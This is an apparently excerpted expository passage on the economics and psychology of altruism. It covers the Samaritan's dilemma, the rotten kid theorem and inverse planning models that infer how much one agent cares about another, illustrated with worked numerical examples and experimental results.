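A grandmother who knows her son's preferences can restrict herself to plans that her descendants will follow. In such a plan, each generation does the best it can, given what later generations will do. *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2023) proves that such plans exist in a broad class of models where each generation divides its wealth between consumption and investment. The proof requires the returns on investment to be random.

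A plan that everyone will keep can still be a bad one. Suppose each generation can plant trees at a cost of 1 to its own payoff, and the trees add 2 to the next generation's payoff. With the weights above, planting changes a generation's total utility by −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4, so if later generations' choices don't depend on its own, no generation plants. Yet if every generation planted, each later one would receive 2 and pay 1. The first generation's total utility would change by

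$$-1 + (0.3 + 0.24 + 0.192 + \dots) = -1 + 1.5 = 0.5$$

and every later generation's would rise by 2.5. Pearce (2008), in *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, made the case that concern for others' total utility can leave generations with inefficient plans of this kind.

Heifetz (2023) proved the seemingly contrary result that consistent plans are efficient if each generation cares about the others' wellbeing, not their choices, and does nothing to change the options open to later generations. Planting trees, leaving a bequest and running up a debt all change those options, so the theorem doesn't apply to the tree planters. It does show that different preferences make generations' plans inefficient only if one generation's actions also change the next one's options.

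### The Samaritan's dilemma

The later generations discussed so far take whatever they receive, but a recipient who plans ahead can change what the helper will want to give. People who know that someone will rescue them have less reason to avoid trouble. The economist James Buchanan named this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975.

*Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) sets out a version of the dilemma with logarithmic utilities. In a small example of the same kind, a child has $12 to spread over two periods. A parent has $6 in the second period, sees what the child has saved and decides how much to give. The child's utility is the sum of the logs of its consumption in the two periods. The parent's utility is the log of what the parent keeps, plus the child's utility.

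Once the child has saved s, the parent does best to leave both of them with the same amount, so the gift is (6 − s)/2. Each extra dollar of savings makes the gift 50 cents smaller, which Lagerlöf compares to a tax on saving. The child, who foresees all this, will have (6 + s)/2 in the second period and chooses s to maximise

$$\ln(12 - s) + \ln\frac{6+s}{2}$$

The answer is s = 3. The child consumes 9, receives 1.5 and then consumes 4.5.

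If the parent could make a binding promise to give exactly 1.5, saving would no longer reduce the gift. The child would save 5.25 and consume 6.75 in each period. The parent would still give 1.5 and keep 4.5, but would be better off because the child is.

| Arrangement | Child saves | Gift | Child consumes | Parent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent decides at the end | 3 | 1.5 | 9, then 4.5 | 4.5 |
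| Binding promise of 1.5 | 5.25 | 1.5 | 6.75 twice | 4.5 |
| Binding refusal to give | 6 | 0 | 6 twice | 6 |

Without something to enforce it, the promise isn't credible. If the child trusts it and saves 5.25, the parent, who has 6, will want to give only 0.375, which leaves each with 5.625. If the child saves nothing, the parent will want to give 3. The child therefore ignores the promise and goes back to saving 3.

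The parent would most prefer a binding refusal to help, but that would leave the child worse off than no arrangement at all. The refusal is also no more credible than the promise, because even after refusing, the parent will still want to give 1.5 to a child who has saved only 3.

The parent would not have this problem if it cared slightly less about the child. If the parent's weight on the child's utility is below 0.8, saving only 3 would bring the child too small a gift to be worthwhile, so the child saves 6 and supports itself. In Lagerlöf's model, the waste also disappears at very high weights, because the gift is then so large that the child would save nothing even if the parent had fixed the amount in advance.

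Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, analyse the same kind of free riding between a social bureau and its client, and between two units of an organisation. Lagerlöf reports that they also found the dilemma remains when the two parties care about each other. Buchanan's version was broader than the altruistic one because he did not say why the Samaritan helps. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that altruism alone doesn't reproduce his account, and adds a parameter for how much the Samaritan dislikes helping someone who doesn't return the kindness.

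### Why a selfish child might behave well

Becker reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 1974, which he called the rotten kid theorem. If a caring head of the household gives money to everyone in it, even the selfish members do best by maximising the family's total income. Suppose a parent has $20, a selfish son has $4, and the parent gives him $8 so that each has $12. If the son then spends $1 to raise the parent's income by $3, the family's total rises to $26, the parent again divides it equally, and the son ends up with $13. If he could instead make $2 by doing $3 worth of damage to the parent's car, the total would fall to $23 and he would end up with $11.50, so he has no reason to do it.

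The parent divides whatever there is, so they don't have to punish anyone or even know who was responsible. Friedman points out in *The Economics of Altruism* that the gift would change in the same way if a stranger or the weather had caused the damage.

*The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) gives a short proof of the theorem for a family in which money is the only good. The proof requires that each member's share rises with family income, that the head is rich enough to give to everyone whatever they do, and that the head moves last. Becker didn't discuss the order of moves. The economist Jack Hirshleifer later illustrated its importance with King Lear, who gave his daughters everything at the start and had nothing left to influence them with.

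In the savings example, however, moving last is exactly what gets the parent into trouble. Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, worked out when each order of moves gives altruists the outcome they most want:

- Moving first works if and only if a recipient's action affects, at the margin, nobody's payoff but their own. The child's saving meets this condition. Damage to the parent's car does not.
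- Moving last works if and only if recipients can't change the price of their welfare, meaning how much the altruist must give up to raise it. The son with the car can't change this price, because a dollar is always worth a dollar to him. The child can, because a gift does more for someone who has saved little.

Some recipients can both reduce the family's income and save too little. In a 1990 model by Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman, a child takes an action that affects the family's income and also decides how much to save. If the parent makes a gift at the end, the child maximises family income but still saves too little.

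Bergstrom had found the exact condition for a family with several children in 1989, in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*. Let $x_i$ be the money spent on child i and let s be the list of everybody's actions. The theorem needs utilities of the form

$$u_i = A(s)\,x_i + B_i(s)$$

The multiplier A must be the same for every child. An action can make money more or less useful to all of them, and it can please or hurt a particular child by a fixed amount, but it can't make a dollar worth more to one child than to another. Friedman's example of a boy who would enjoy kicking his sister fits this form if the kick has a fixed dollar value for both children. The boy refrains if the kick would hurt her more than it would please him.

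A child who can change only its own multiplier, the utility it gets from each extra dollar, can exploit the parent. Suppose a parent divides $20 between two children so as to maximise the sum of the square roots of their utilities. At first each dollar gives either child one unit of utility, so each gets $10. The daughter then takes up riding. She is miserable without money for it, which lowers her baseline utility by 7.5, but each dollar spent on her now adds 1.5 units. The parent responds by spending $14 on her and $6 on her brother, and her utility rises from 10 to 13.5. If she had never taken up riding, the parent could have given her the same 13.5 and left her brother with 6.5. The riding is wasteful, but she gains from it because the parent spends more on her when each dollar raises her utility more.

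So the rotten kid theorem is a poor reason to expect recipients in general to behave well. It applies where money measures everything they care about, and Bergstrom lists several realistic changes that make it fail, such as letting children value leisure or choose when to consume.

### Threats that an altruist won't carry out

Agreements often hold because each side would punish a breach. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish.

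Suppose Ana is thinking of starting a business with Dan, who is selfish. If he is honest, each gains 1. If he cheats, he gains 3 and she loses 2, unless she closes the business, in which case each loses 1. A selfish Ana would close it, since losing 1 is better than losing 2. Dan knows this, so he would stay honest. But if Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on Dan's payoff, closing the business after he cheats is worth −1.5 to her and keeping it open is worth −0.5. She would keep it open, so he would cheat. Ana therefore does better not to start the business, and both miss the gain of 1 they would have had if she were selfish.

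Dan's affection would help if it were strong enough. If he put a weight above two thirds on Ana's payoff, he wouldn't want to cheat even if he were sure she would forgive him. At a weight of one half he would still want to, so two moderately caring partners do worse here than two selfish ones.

Bernheim and Stark also describe couples in which more love makes both people less happy. Suppose Ana's own payoff is 3, Dan's is −3, and he puts a weight of 0.5 on her total utility. If she doesn't care about him, her total utility is 3 and his is −1.5. If she comes to put a weight of 0.5 on his total utility, hers falls to 2 because he is unhappy, and his falls to −2 because she is less happy. This comparison treats total utility as a measure of happiness. If it only represents what each person prefers, comparing Ana's utility before and after her preferences change doesn't show that she has become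 worse off.

### Promises, trusts and rules

The parent in the savings example needs to resist two temptations: giving less to a child who has saved a lot, and giving more to one who has saved little. A strict promise to give 1.5 prevents both, but it makes no exception for bad luck. If a thief takes the child's savings, the child is left with 1.5 and the parent with 4.5, and the parent cannot give more without breaking the promise.

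If the parent can get at the money early, it can put 1.5 in a trust that pays out in the second period. The parent can't take the money back, so a child who saves 5.25 can consume 6.75 in each period. The trust is also more forgiving, because the parent can still step in after a theft. A child could try to exploit this by saving little, but at best it would consume 9 and then 4.5, as before, which it likes less. The trust works this well only because it leaves the parent with too little to be worth exploiting, so a richer parent would face the dilemma again.

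Forcing the child to save can help the parent but hurt the child. Economists have used the Samaritan's dilemma to justify compulsory social insurance, arguing that people who must save can't free ride. If the law makes the child save 5.25 but the parent can still choose the gift, the parent gives 0.375. The child consumes 6.75 and then 5.625, which leaves it worse off than when it chose how much to save, while the parent is better off. For both to gain, the law would have to protect the gift as well.

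Transfers in kind suit a helper who will still have money later, such as a government, because a recipient can spend an early cash grant and come back for more. Bruce and Waldman, and separately Stephen Coate, argued in the 1990s that everyone can gain if the early help takes a form that the recipient can't consume at once, such as an investment that is hard to sell. This makes gifts in kind a less reliable sign of paternalism, because even a helper who fully respects the recipient's preferences has a reason not to give cash. But the helper needs to know which investment is worth making, and a poor choice could do more harm than the undersaving it prevents.

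Sometimes a helper benefits from knowing less. If the parent doesn't know how much income the child will have in the second period, the child's savings offer a clue, because a child who expects to be poor has more reason to save. Lagerlöf shows that a child with low expected income may then save more than it would if the parent knew its future income, to prove that its need is real. This child saves the efficient amount when the parent's altruism is fairly weak, but may save too much when that altruism is strong. A child with better prospects saves as little as it would if the parent knew.

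Generations can't sign contracts with one another, but a shared rule might serve instead. Suppose each generation of tree planters believes that its descendants will plant only if every earlier generation has planted. Planting then adds 0.5 to its total utility, so it plants. The rule is weak because a generation that finds the planting has stopped would like to start it again. If everyone expects the next generation to do so, skipping a turn no longer ends the planting, and each generation prefers to skip.

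A binding law avoids this problem, though only some laws benefit everyone they bind. In *Commitment and Welfare*, Caliendo and Findley (2014) study one person's successive selves and find that the earliest self's preferred plan passes a Pareto test across all of them once the number of selves exceeds a threshold, which can be as low as three. In the tree example, if the last generation has nobody to plant for, a law that makes all the others plant benefits everyone only if there are at least five generations. With four, the first generation loses slightly.

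Galperti and Strulovici also consider a planner who adds up the total utilities of all generations, weighting the generation t steps ahead by $a^t$. In the linear case, this sum is the $W_0$ of the derivation above, so the planner's weights on the generations' own payoffs are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. These weights fall by the same factor at every step, so the planner is time consistent although no generation is. This doesn't generally hold for other kinds of altruism. If each generation cares directly only about its children, for example, adding up total utilities with their own discount factor produces an inconsistent planner. Even in the linear case, the planner would have the grandmother give up more than she would choose to. Under the planner's rule, she would give up 1 whenever her son gained more than 1.25, which is the rule she would like him to follow for his daughter. Left to herself,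 she would give up 1 only if he gained more than 3.33.

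## How can an observer tell that an agent cares about another?

The child in the savings example could exploit its parent because it knew how much the parent cared. People rarely know this about one another, so they have to judge it from behaviour. The planner that Ullman and colleagues built computes what a helper with a given welfare weight will do. An observer can run it in reverse, working out which weight would make the helper's actions sensible. Cognitive scientists call this inverse planning.

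### Planning in reverse

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. An observer starts with a probability for each possible weight w, multiplies it by the chance that an agent with that weight would have acted as this one did, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$P(w \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid w)\,P(w)$$

In the boulder example, moving the boulder lowers the helper's own utility by 2 and raises the recipient's by 4. Suppose an observer thinks the weight the helper gives the recipient's utility is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the helper follows the softmax rule with β = 1.

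- If the weight is 1, moving the boulder is worth 6 to the helper and leaving it is worth 4, so the helper moves it with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88.
- If the weight is 0, moving the boulder is worth −2 and leaving it is worth 0, so the helper moves it with probability 0.12.

After seeing the boulder move, the observer's probability that the weight is 1 is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.88$$

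(This is also the chance that a caring helper moves the boulder, but the two match only because 0.88 and 0.12 happen to add up to 1.) An observer who initially thought that only one agent in ten had a weight of 1 would end up at 0.45. If the observer who began with even odds saw the same helper move another boulder, their estimate would rise from 0.88 to 0.98.

Help is better evidence of caring when the helper gives up more to provide it. If moving the boulder took no effort, an indifferent agent would do it half the time, so seeing it done would raise the observer's probability that the helper cares to only 0.66. If the effort subtracted 4 from the helper's utility, the probability would rise to 0.97, because an indifferent agent would almost never move the boulder. If the helper itself gained 3 from a clear path, the probability would rise to only 0.58.

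Failing to help is harder to interpret. Suppose the observer also considers a weight of −1, and all three weights are equally likely at first. If the helper leaves the boulder where it is, the probability of a weight of 1 drops to 0.06, while the probabilities of indifference (a weight of 0) and ill will (a weight of −1) rise to 0.44 and 0.50. Rolling a boulder into a clear path would be much better evidence of ill will, since an indifferent agent wouldn't make the effort.

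Ullman and colleagues compared this kind of reasoning with the judgements of 20 adults. They animated 24 scenarios in the maze with the flower and the tree, and showed each one in full and in three shorter versions, which made 96 clips. After each clip, viewers said whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping the small agent or was hindering it. Nobody told them what the small agent wanted. The model also had to infer this, by considering every combination of goals for the two agents and calculating how likely their moves would be under each.

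The rival model had no planner. It used ten visible cues, such as the large agent's distance from the small one and whether that distance was shrinking, and Ullman and colleagues fitted the importance of each cue to the viewers' own average answers. The correlations with people's judgements were as follows:

| Judgement | Inverse planning | Visible cues |
|---|---|---|
| All goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
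| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The overall difference is small because cues are good at showing that an agent is heading for a tree, even though they are poor at separating help from hindrance. A push, a step aside and a shifted boulder look quite different, and each can help or hinder, depending on where the small agent wants to go. The cue-based model also generalised poorly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, the correlation fell to 0.42. They had chosen the range of reward settings for their own model partly by how well it fitted, but this gave it much less freedom than the cue-based model had with its ten adjustable cues.

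After the full videos, people and the inverse-planning model agreed on the most likely goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios, but they differed more often partway through. In one scenario, the small agent is about to enter the room with the flower when the large agent comes up from below, pushes it one step forward and goes off to the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. The model did not infer help from it, because the small agent was nearly there and a helper could have saved the effort. The viewers may have been imagining something like a warm glow, where a helper values the act of helping and so has a reason to push anyway, or they may just have reacted to the push.

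### What a single choice reveals

Outside a maze, people often have to judge an agent from a single choice. Jern and Kemp tested whether people assume that friends, strangers and enemies put different weights on each other's payoffs. In their experiment, Alice picks one of two kinds of sweet, and she and Bob both get that kind. The 80 participants learned three of four facts and estimated the fourth: which sweet Alice liked, which one she thought Bob liked, whether they were friends, strangers or enemies, and which sweet she picked.

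In the basic model, friends want each other to do well, enemies want each other to do badly, and strangers care more about themselves than about each other. For example, if Alice picks the sweet that she and another person both like less, they are probably enemies. Across 22 conditions, the model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a model that did not distinguish between the relationships.

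People also expected three things that the basic model doesn't assume: that friends would put each other first, that strangers would wish each other well, and that enemies would care more about their own payoffs than about hurting each other. So if Alice and Bob are enemies who like the same sweet, people expect Alice to pick it, even though Bob will enjoy it too. Adding these assumptions raised the correlation to 0.96. Jern and Kemp drew the assumptions from the same answers they used to test them, so the improvement isn't independent confirmation. But they note that people in these relationships do broadly choose this way.

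A relationship also affects what people do together for reasons other than concern. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that coworkers can be strongly invested in one another's success and still be on formal terms. Their model treats a relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall or a hill. Two people choose an action jointly, and its cost is the physical effort plus a discomfort that shrinks as they become closer:

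$$\text{discomfort} = \text{risk} \times (1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

Here the risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

Suppose two people are sharing a burrito. They can both bite from it, with a risk of 4, or fetch a knife, which takes 1 unit of effort. If γ is 1, biting causes discomfort of 0.4 for a close couple (I = 0.9) and 3.6 for two formal colleagues (I = 0.1). An observer who initially considers both relationships equally likely, and assumes softmax choice with β = 1, will be 90% sure that the pair are close after seeing them bite. If fetching a knife would take 5 units of effort, the observer will be only 55% sure, because colleagues would probably bite too.

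Chen and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,554 participants read short stories about everyday situations of this kind. The model captured people's inferences about what the pair wanted, their physical surroundings and how close their relationship was. In most earlier tests of inverse planning, experimenters fixed the list of possible actions in advance. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model propose what else the pair could have done. This matters because the same action can mean different things depending on the alternatives. A model that left out discomfort could explain the shared burrito only by the pair's appetites and the trouble of finding a knife.

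People can also show concern by what they leave for others. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, give the example of a subway rider who leaves a seat free for a pregnant passenger. A rider who openly offers the seat might instead be hoping to impress someone. When a person helps a friend move house, the friendship may explain the help better than a generous character.

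In their experiments, a chooser takes two treats from a box of two brownies and two cupcakes, and a colleague gets whatever is left. Some trials have only three treats. Participants see what the chooser likes, what the chooser thinks the colleague likes and what the chooser takes, and then rate how much the chooser values each person's preferences. The model is a weighted sum of the chooser's reward and the reward the chooser expects the colleague to get, since the chooser may not know the colleague's tastes.

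What the chooser knows about the colleague's tastes can reverse people's judgements. Suppose the chooser prefers brownies. If the chooser doesn't know what the colleague likes, taking one treat of each kind looks considerate and taking both brownies looks selfish. If the chooser knows that the colleague prefers cupcakes, taking both brownies gives both people what they like, and participants rated the chooser who did this as caring about both. Taking one of each looked inconsiderate in this case, although it leaves the colleague with more variety.

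Davis et al. found that their model could explain the first of these patterns only if it assumed that a second treat of the same kind is less enjoyable than the first. Suppose the colleague values a favourite treat at 2, the other kind at 1, and a second treat of either kind at half as much as the first. One of each is then worth 3 to the colleague. Two of the same kind are worth 3 or 1.5, so 2.25 on average if the chooser has no idea which is the favourite. Without this drop in value, two of the same kind would be worth 4 or 2, an average of 3, so all the choices would be equally considerate.

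In three experiments of 40 adults each, the correlations between the model and people's average ratings were 0.89, 0.87 and 0.91. In one experiment, participants had to judge tastes from past purchases, and in another the chooser didn't know which colleague would come next. In those two experiments, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.41 for a model based only on what the chooser gave up, and 0.01 and 0.35 for a model based only on what the colleague got. People seem to consider both the sacrifice and the benefit.

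In a fourth experiment, 40 other adults learned how much the chooser cared and had to infer what the chooser knew. When a caring chooser took both burgers from a box of burgers and veggie wraps, participants inferred that the chooser thought the colleague preferred wraps. When a selfish chooser did the same, they inferred that the chooser probably didn't know the colleague's preference. The model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91 when it included the assumption that caring people are more likely to learn what others like, and 0.56 when it did not. Davis and colleagues did not test whether people also expect someone who wants to do harm to learn what others like.

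### Meaning to help and making a difference

A small child who wants to help with the shopping may only slow things down. An observer can infer the child's intention by inverse planning, but to decide whether the child helped, the observer has to ask how the shopping would have gone without the child. Wu and colleagues built both questions into a model of how people assign responsibility:

$$\text{responsibility} = \alpha + \beta_1 \times \text{intention} + \beta_2 \times \text{counterfactual}$$

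The intention term measures how sure people are that the agent intended the outcome. The counterfactual term is the probability that the outcome would have been different without the agent. To estimate this probability, a computer removes the agent from the scene and simulates the other agent's journey many times. In each simulation, the other agent tends to follow its actual path at first. Once it leaves that path, it chooses its own route with some randomness.

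In the first experiment, a blue agent could move boxes while a red agent tried to reach a star before time ran out. Two hundred people watched 30 such scenes. One group of 50 rated blue's intention, and other groups of the same size rated how red would have done alone, how much effort blue had made, and how responsible blue was for the result. On scales from 0 to 100, the best-fitting formula was

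$$\text{responsibility} = 2.7 + 0.69 \times \text{intention} + 0.25 \times \text{counterfactual}$$

If blue clearly meant to help and red would certainly have failed without blue, the formula gives blue a responsibility of about 97 for red's success. If blue clearly meant to help but red would have succeeded anyway, blue's responsibility is about 72. If red would certainly have failed without blue but blue didn't mean to help, it is about 28.

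The formula correlated with people's ratings of responsibility at 0.93. Intention alone reached 0.90, so the counterfactual term adds little to the correlation, although the combined formula best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. The counterfactual term alone reached 0.68. Replacing intention with effort gave 0.74, since effort can go into either helping or hindering. Wu and colleagues used other participants' average ratings of intention and counterfactuals in the formula, so these correlations compare the judgments of different groups of people. Their computer model predicted those average ratings separately, with correlations of 0.93 for intentions and 0.97 for counterfactuals.

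The second experiment had 150 participants and 24 scenes in which the agents reason about each other. In some, blue only pretends to help. People now gave more weight to the difference blue made (0.55) than to its intention (0.38). The combined formula again did best on average, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for the counterfactual alone and 0.83 for intention alone. But it best described only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility, and the simpler formulas described the rest better. Averages can hide this, because a group in which some people look only at intentions and others only at consequences will seem to weigh both. Wu and colleagues suggest that people varied more because they were less certain about these scenes, and participants' ratings of intentions and counterfactuals were indeed closer to the middle of the scale.

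The third experiment asked 100 people about red's responsibility. Red and blue met twice in the same maze, and red failed the second time, either by ignoring help that had worked before or by walking into the same obstruction again. People who had seen both meetings rated red's responsibility for the second failure at 73, compared with 44 among people who had seen only the second. Those who had seen both held blue less responsible, at 50 rather than 60. To model the judgements about red, Wu and colleagues asked whether it would have succeeded if it had learned the right lesson about blue. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with people's judgements, compared with 0.98 for the judgements about blue. It remains puzzling that people who had seen blue hinder red twice in exactly the same way were more divided about blue's intentions than people who had seen it once.

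Taking the agent out of the scene is only one possible comparison. Suppose a passer-by would have moved the boulder if the helper hadn't. The helper then made no difference to whether the recipient reached its goal, but the recipient would probably still thank the helper, not the passer-by. Wu and colleagues mention other comparisons, such as replacing the agent with a different person in the same role, and say it is an open question how people choose between them.

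### What young children take helping to be

Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested whether young children understand helping as raising another agent's utility. Earlier studies had found that infants prefer to reach for a character that has helped another, though several later studies cast doubt on this finding. Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show what infants think a helper is trying to do.

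Their first three experiments were with 12-month-olds, 24 in each. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. After watching a helper clear a shorter path for a recipient several times, they saw two new events, one that fitted the utility account and one that didn't:

- In Experiment 1A, the helper opened a door to a short path or, at the same cost to itself, a door to a longer one. Infants looked for 17.8 seconds on average at the short path and 20.8 seconds at the long one.
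- In Experiment 1B, the helper removed an obstacle from the recipient's way or removed one that wasn't in its way. Infants looked for 16.4 and 15.9 seconds.
- In Experiment 1C, a control, the helper always cleared the way, and the recipient either went straight to its goal or made a needless detour. Infants looked for 10.0 seconds at the direct route and 17.3 seconds at the detour.

The researchers summarised each result with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if infants tell the two events apart than if they don't. It was 0.54 in Experiment 1A, which is nearly uninformative, and 0.11 in Experiment 1B, which favours no difference by about nine to one. In the control it was 324. So the infants understood that the recipient had a goal and expected it to take an efficient route, but they didn't seem to expect the helper to save the recipient effort.

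Three simpler ideas of helping could explain why infants sometimes seem to recognise it:

- **Imitation.** In most of the scenes that earlier studies used, the helper partly copies what the recipient was doing, for instance by pushing it the way it was already trying to go. Infants may notice only the copying.
- **Enabling.** Infants may think that a helper makes it possible to reach a goal, without keeping track of how much effort the help saves.
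- **Joint action.** Infants may see two agents working towards a goal that they share, both of whom benefit when they reach it.

The infants' results are compatible with ideas like these. In Experiment 1A, for example, opening either door let the recipient reach its goal, so an infant who thought of helping as enabling would have had no reason to be surprised.

The researchers then tested 64 three-year-olds by video call. The children met a green circle called a kobo, which collects apples and sometimes has to walk round rocks to reach them. In one task, rocks blocked a short path and a long path, and the experimenter asked the child to help by choosing which rock to move. There was one apple in one trial and two in the other. In another task, the child watched two other kobos move rocks and said which one had helped.

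| Trial | Correct answers | 89% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a rock, one apple | 58.7% | 47–73% |
| Choose a rock, two apples | 45.3% | 33–57% |
| Who helped, a helper or one that moved an irrelevant rock? | 61.4% | 51–75% |
| Who helped, a helper or one that blocked the short path? | 64.1% | 54–78% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the children identified a helper slightly more often than chance but didn't reliably choose the most useful way to help. Even the successes need some caution. When the other kobo had moved an irrelevant rock, 33 of the 64 children first answered that both had helped, and the experimenter then asked them to pick one. Only four first answered "both" when the other kobo had blocked the path, but that question always came last, so practice may have made it easier.

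Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds think of helping as raising the recipient's utility. The children's answers about who helped are evidence against the view that they think of helping as enabling, because the green kobo could have reached the apple without help and the children still tended to pick the one that shortened its path. The evidence against the joint-action view is weaker. Partners in a shared task should keep their combined effort low, so children who thought of helping this way should have moved the rock on the short path, and they didn't reliably do so. But the researchers had predicted the same choice from their own account. They explain the result by suggesting that children count any improvement as help, and a defender of the joint-action view could make a similar allowance.

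The children may have chosen badly for other reasons. Three-year-olds may have trouble comparing two things that haven't happened yet. They also had no character of their own on the screen, so they may have imagined themselves somewhere in the scene and picked the rock that was easier for *them* to reach.

### Telling concern from private taste

In the boulder calculation at the start, an agent that didn't care had no reason to move the boulder. Suppose instead that this agent enjoys moving boulders and gets 4 from doing it. Its gain is then 4 − 2 = 2, the same as an agent with a weight of 1 and no such taste gains by helping. Both move the boulder 88% of the time, so an observer who only sees them with the same recipient can't tell them apart, however many times they watch.

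A new recipient solves the problem. If the newcomer is going the other way and the boulder makes no difference to it, the boulder enthusiast still moves it 88% of the time, but the altruist does so only 12% of the time. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed this idea into a general method. In their model, the total reward of agent i in a group of n is

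$$R_i = r_i + \frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} r_k$$

where r is what each agent gets for itself and λ is a welfare weight, spread evenly over the other members. Every agent knows the others' rewards and follows a softmax policy that responds to theirs.

Even if an observer knows every weight, watching a single group can't rule out a kind of reward adjustment that researchers call potential shaping. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent gets an extra reward of 9 for entering a room and a penalty of 10 for leaving it at the next step. The penalty is worth 9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel out. If the agent stays for good, it loses 1 at every step, which also comes to 9 after discounting. The agent therefore behaves exactly as it would without the adjustment.

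One extra agent can be enough to remove the ambiguity. If a game takes two players, Ana, Ben and Carl can form three pairs, and each of them appears in two. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer who knows the agents' policies in these pairs can recover every weight exactly and every agent's own rewards up to a constant. The proof requires that changing partners makes enough difference to the effects of each agent's actions.

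Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) give the proof in an earlier version of the paper. They suppose that the observer has Ana's weight wrong, then look for another error that could hide the mistake.

- The observer could adjust the long-run value that Ana attaches to each state. But with two sufficiently different partners, the only adjustment that fits her behaviour is the same in every state, while the effect of a wrong weight varies from state to state.
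- The observer could adjust Ana's own rewards. But the adjustment that works when she is with Ben is wrong when she is with Carl.
- The observer could adjust the partners' rewards, for instance by halving Ana's weight on Ben and doubling everything Ben gets. Ana would then behave as before, but Ben would have to choose more consistently than he really does.

The argument about Ben's consistency solves the problem of scale by assuming that every agent has the same β, so that the consistency of a person's choices shows how much is at stake for them. If Ben is simply more erratic than Ana, the observer will underestimate his rewards and overestimate how much weight she gives them, and watching more groups won't correct these errors.

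Villin and Dimitrakakis tested several inference methods on simulated agents, measuring errors on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Their best method infers which policies the agents are probably following, then searches for rewards and weights under which those policies would be close to a softmax response. In randomly generated three-player games with 512 states, its error in estimating the weights was 0.024 with data from four groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group. Another method, which assumes that the agents are in exact softmax equilibrium, had an error of only 0.059 with one group. That assumption was true in these games, so correct assumptions about how agents choose can partly make up for observing only one group.

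They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, two of whom work at a time. After inferring what each chef wanted, they built an artificial chef that could give its partner's rewards any weight they chose. When the best inference method used data from all three pairs, the artificial chef behaved almost as if it knew everyone's true rewards. When a rival method used data from one pair and got the rewards wrong, making the artificial chef more altruistic didn't help its partner and sometimes left the partner worse off.

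The model also assumes that each agent puts the same weight on everyone it meets, which Villin and Dimitrakakis present as a simplification. Jern and Kemp's participants expected people to treat friends, strangers and enemies very differently. If an agent clears the path for Dan but not for Eve, who needs it just as much, it may just like Dan better. An observer who assumes equal weights will instead look for a private reason the agent wanted Dan's path clear.

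## Do people help in the way the model says?

Inferring a helper's welfare weight from its actions assumes that the helper acts on such a weight. Researchers have tested this assumption on people by fitting weights to their choices and checking how well the weights account for their behaviour. In these studies, participants divided points, harvested each other's vegetables, moved coloured blocks or said whether they would help a stranger.

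### Fitted weights

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 students play a dictator game with two options at a time. A chooser might decide between (5, 2) and (3, 4), where the first number is the chooser's points and the second is the other player's. All four numbers were random, from 1 to 5, so choosers were sometimes ahead and sometimes behind, and how much they had to give up to help the other player varied. The students also took turns predicting what someone else would choose.

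Stanley and colleagues fitted 476 utility functions to these choices and predictions and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. Analysts usually treat a lead of 10 as decisive. The best-scoring function puts a weight on each player's points, adds Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being ahead and behind, and has exponents that let utility rise faster or slower than points. Dropping the weight on the other's points worsens its score by 442, and making the two penalties equal worsens it by 233. Among functions with only a weight on the other's points and an exponent, the best is 769 behind the top function, while pure selfishness is 1,444 behind.

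On average, choosers put a weight of 0.68 on their own points and 0.05 on the other's, with penalties of 0.26 for being ahead and 0.02 for being behind. Individuals varied widely, and 37 of the 73 students had a negative weight on the other's points. Eight had a negative weight on their own points, which may reflect hasty clicking under an eight-second limit more than a desire for fewer points.

The 30 students with two positive weights put, on average, about three quarters of their total weight on their own points, three times as much as on the other person's. The paper also reports an average ratio of nine to one, but a few students who put almost no weight on the other person's points can greatly raise an average of ratios. The share of students with ill will is 27% in the paper's introduction but 51% in its results.

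These students would give up more than the small average weight of 0.05 suggests. Ignoring the exponents, a chooser with the average weights who is ahead values the other person's next point at 0.05 + 0.26 = 0.31 and their own at 0.68 − 0.26 = 0.42, so they would give up about 0.7 of a point to get the other person one point. When behind, they would give up less than a twentieth of a point. Charness and Rabin called this pattern social-welfare preferences.

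The larger penalty for being ahead contradicts Fehr and Schmidt's assumption. The contradiction remains when the average weights are put into Fehr and Schmidt's form, where the penalty is about 0.42 for being ahead (β) and slightly below zero for being behind (α). Stanley and colleagues say their result also contradicts other work, including a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi.

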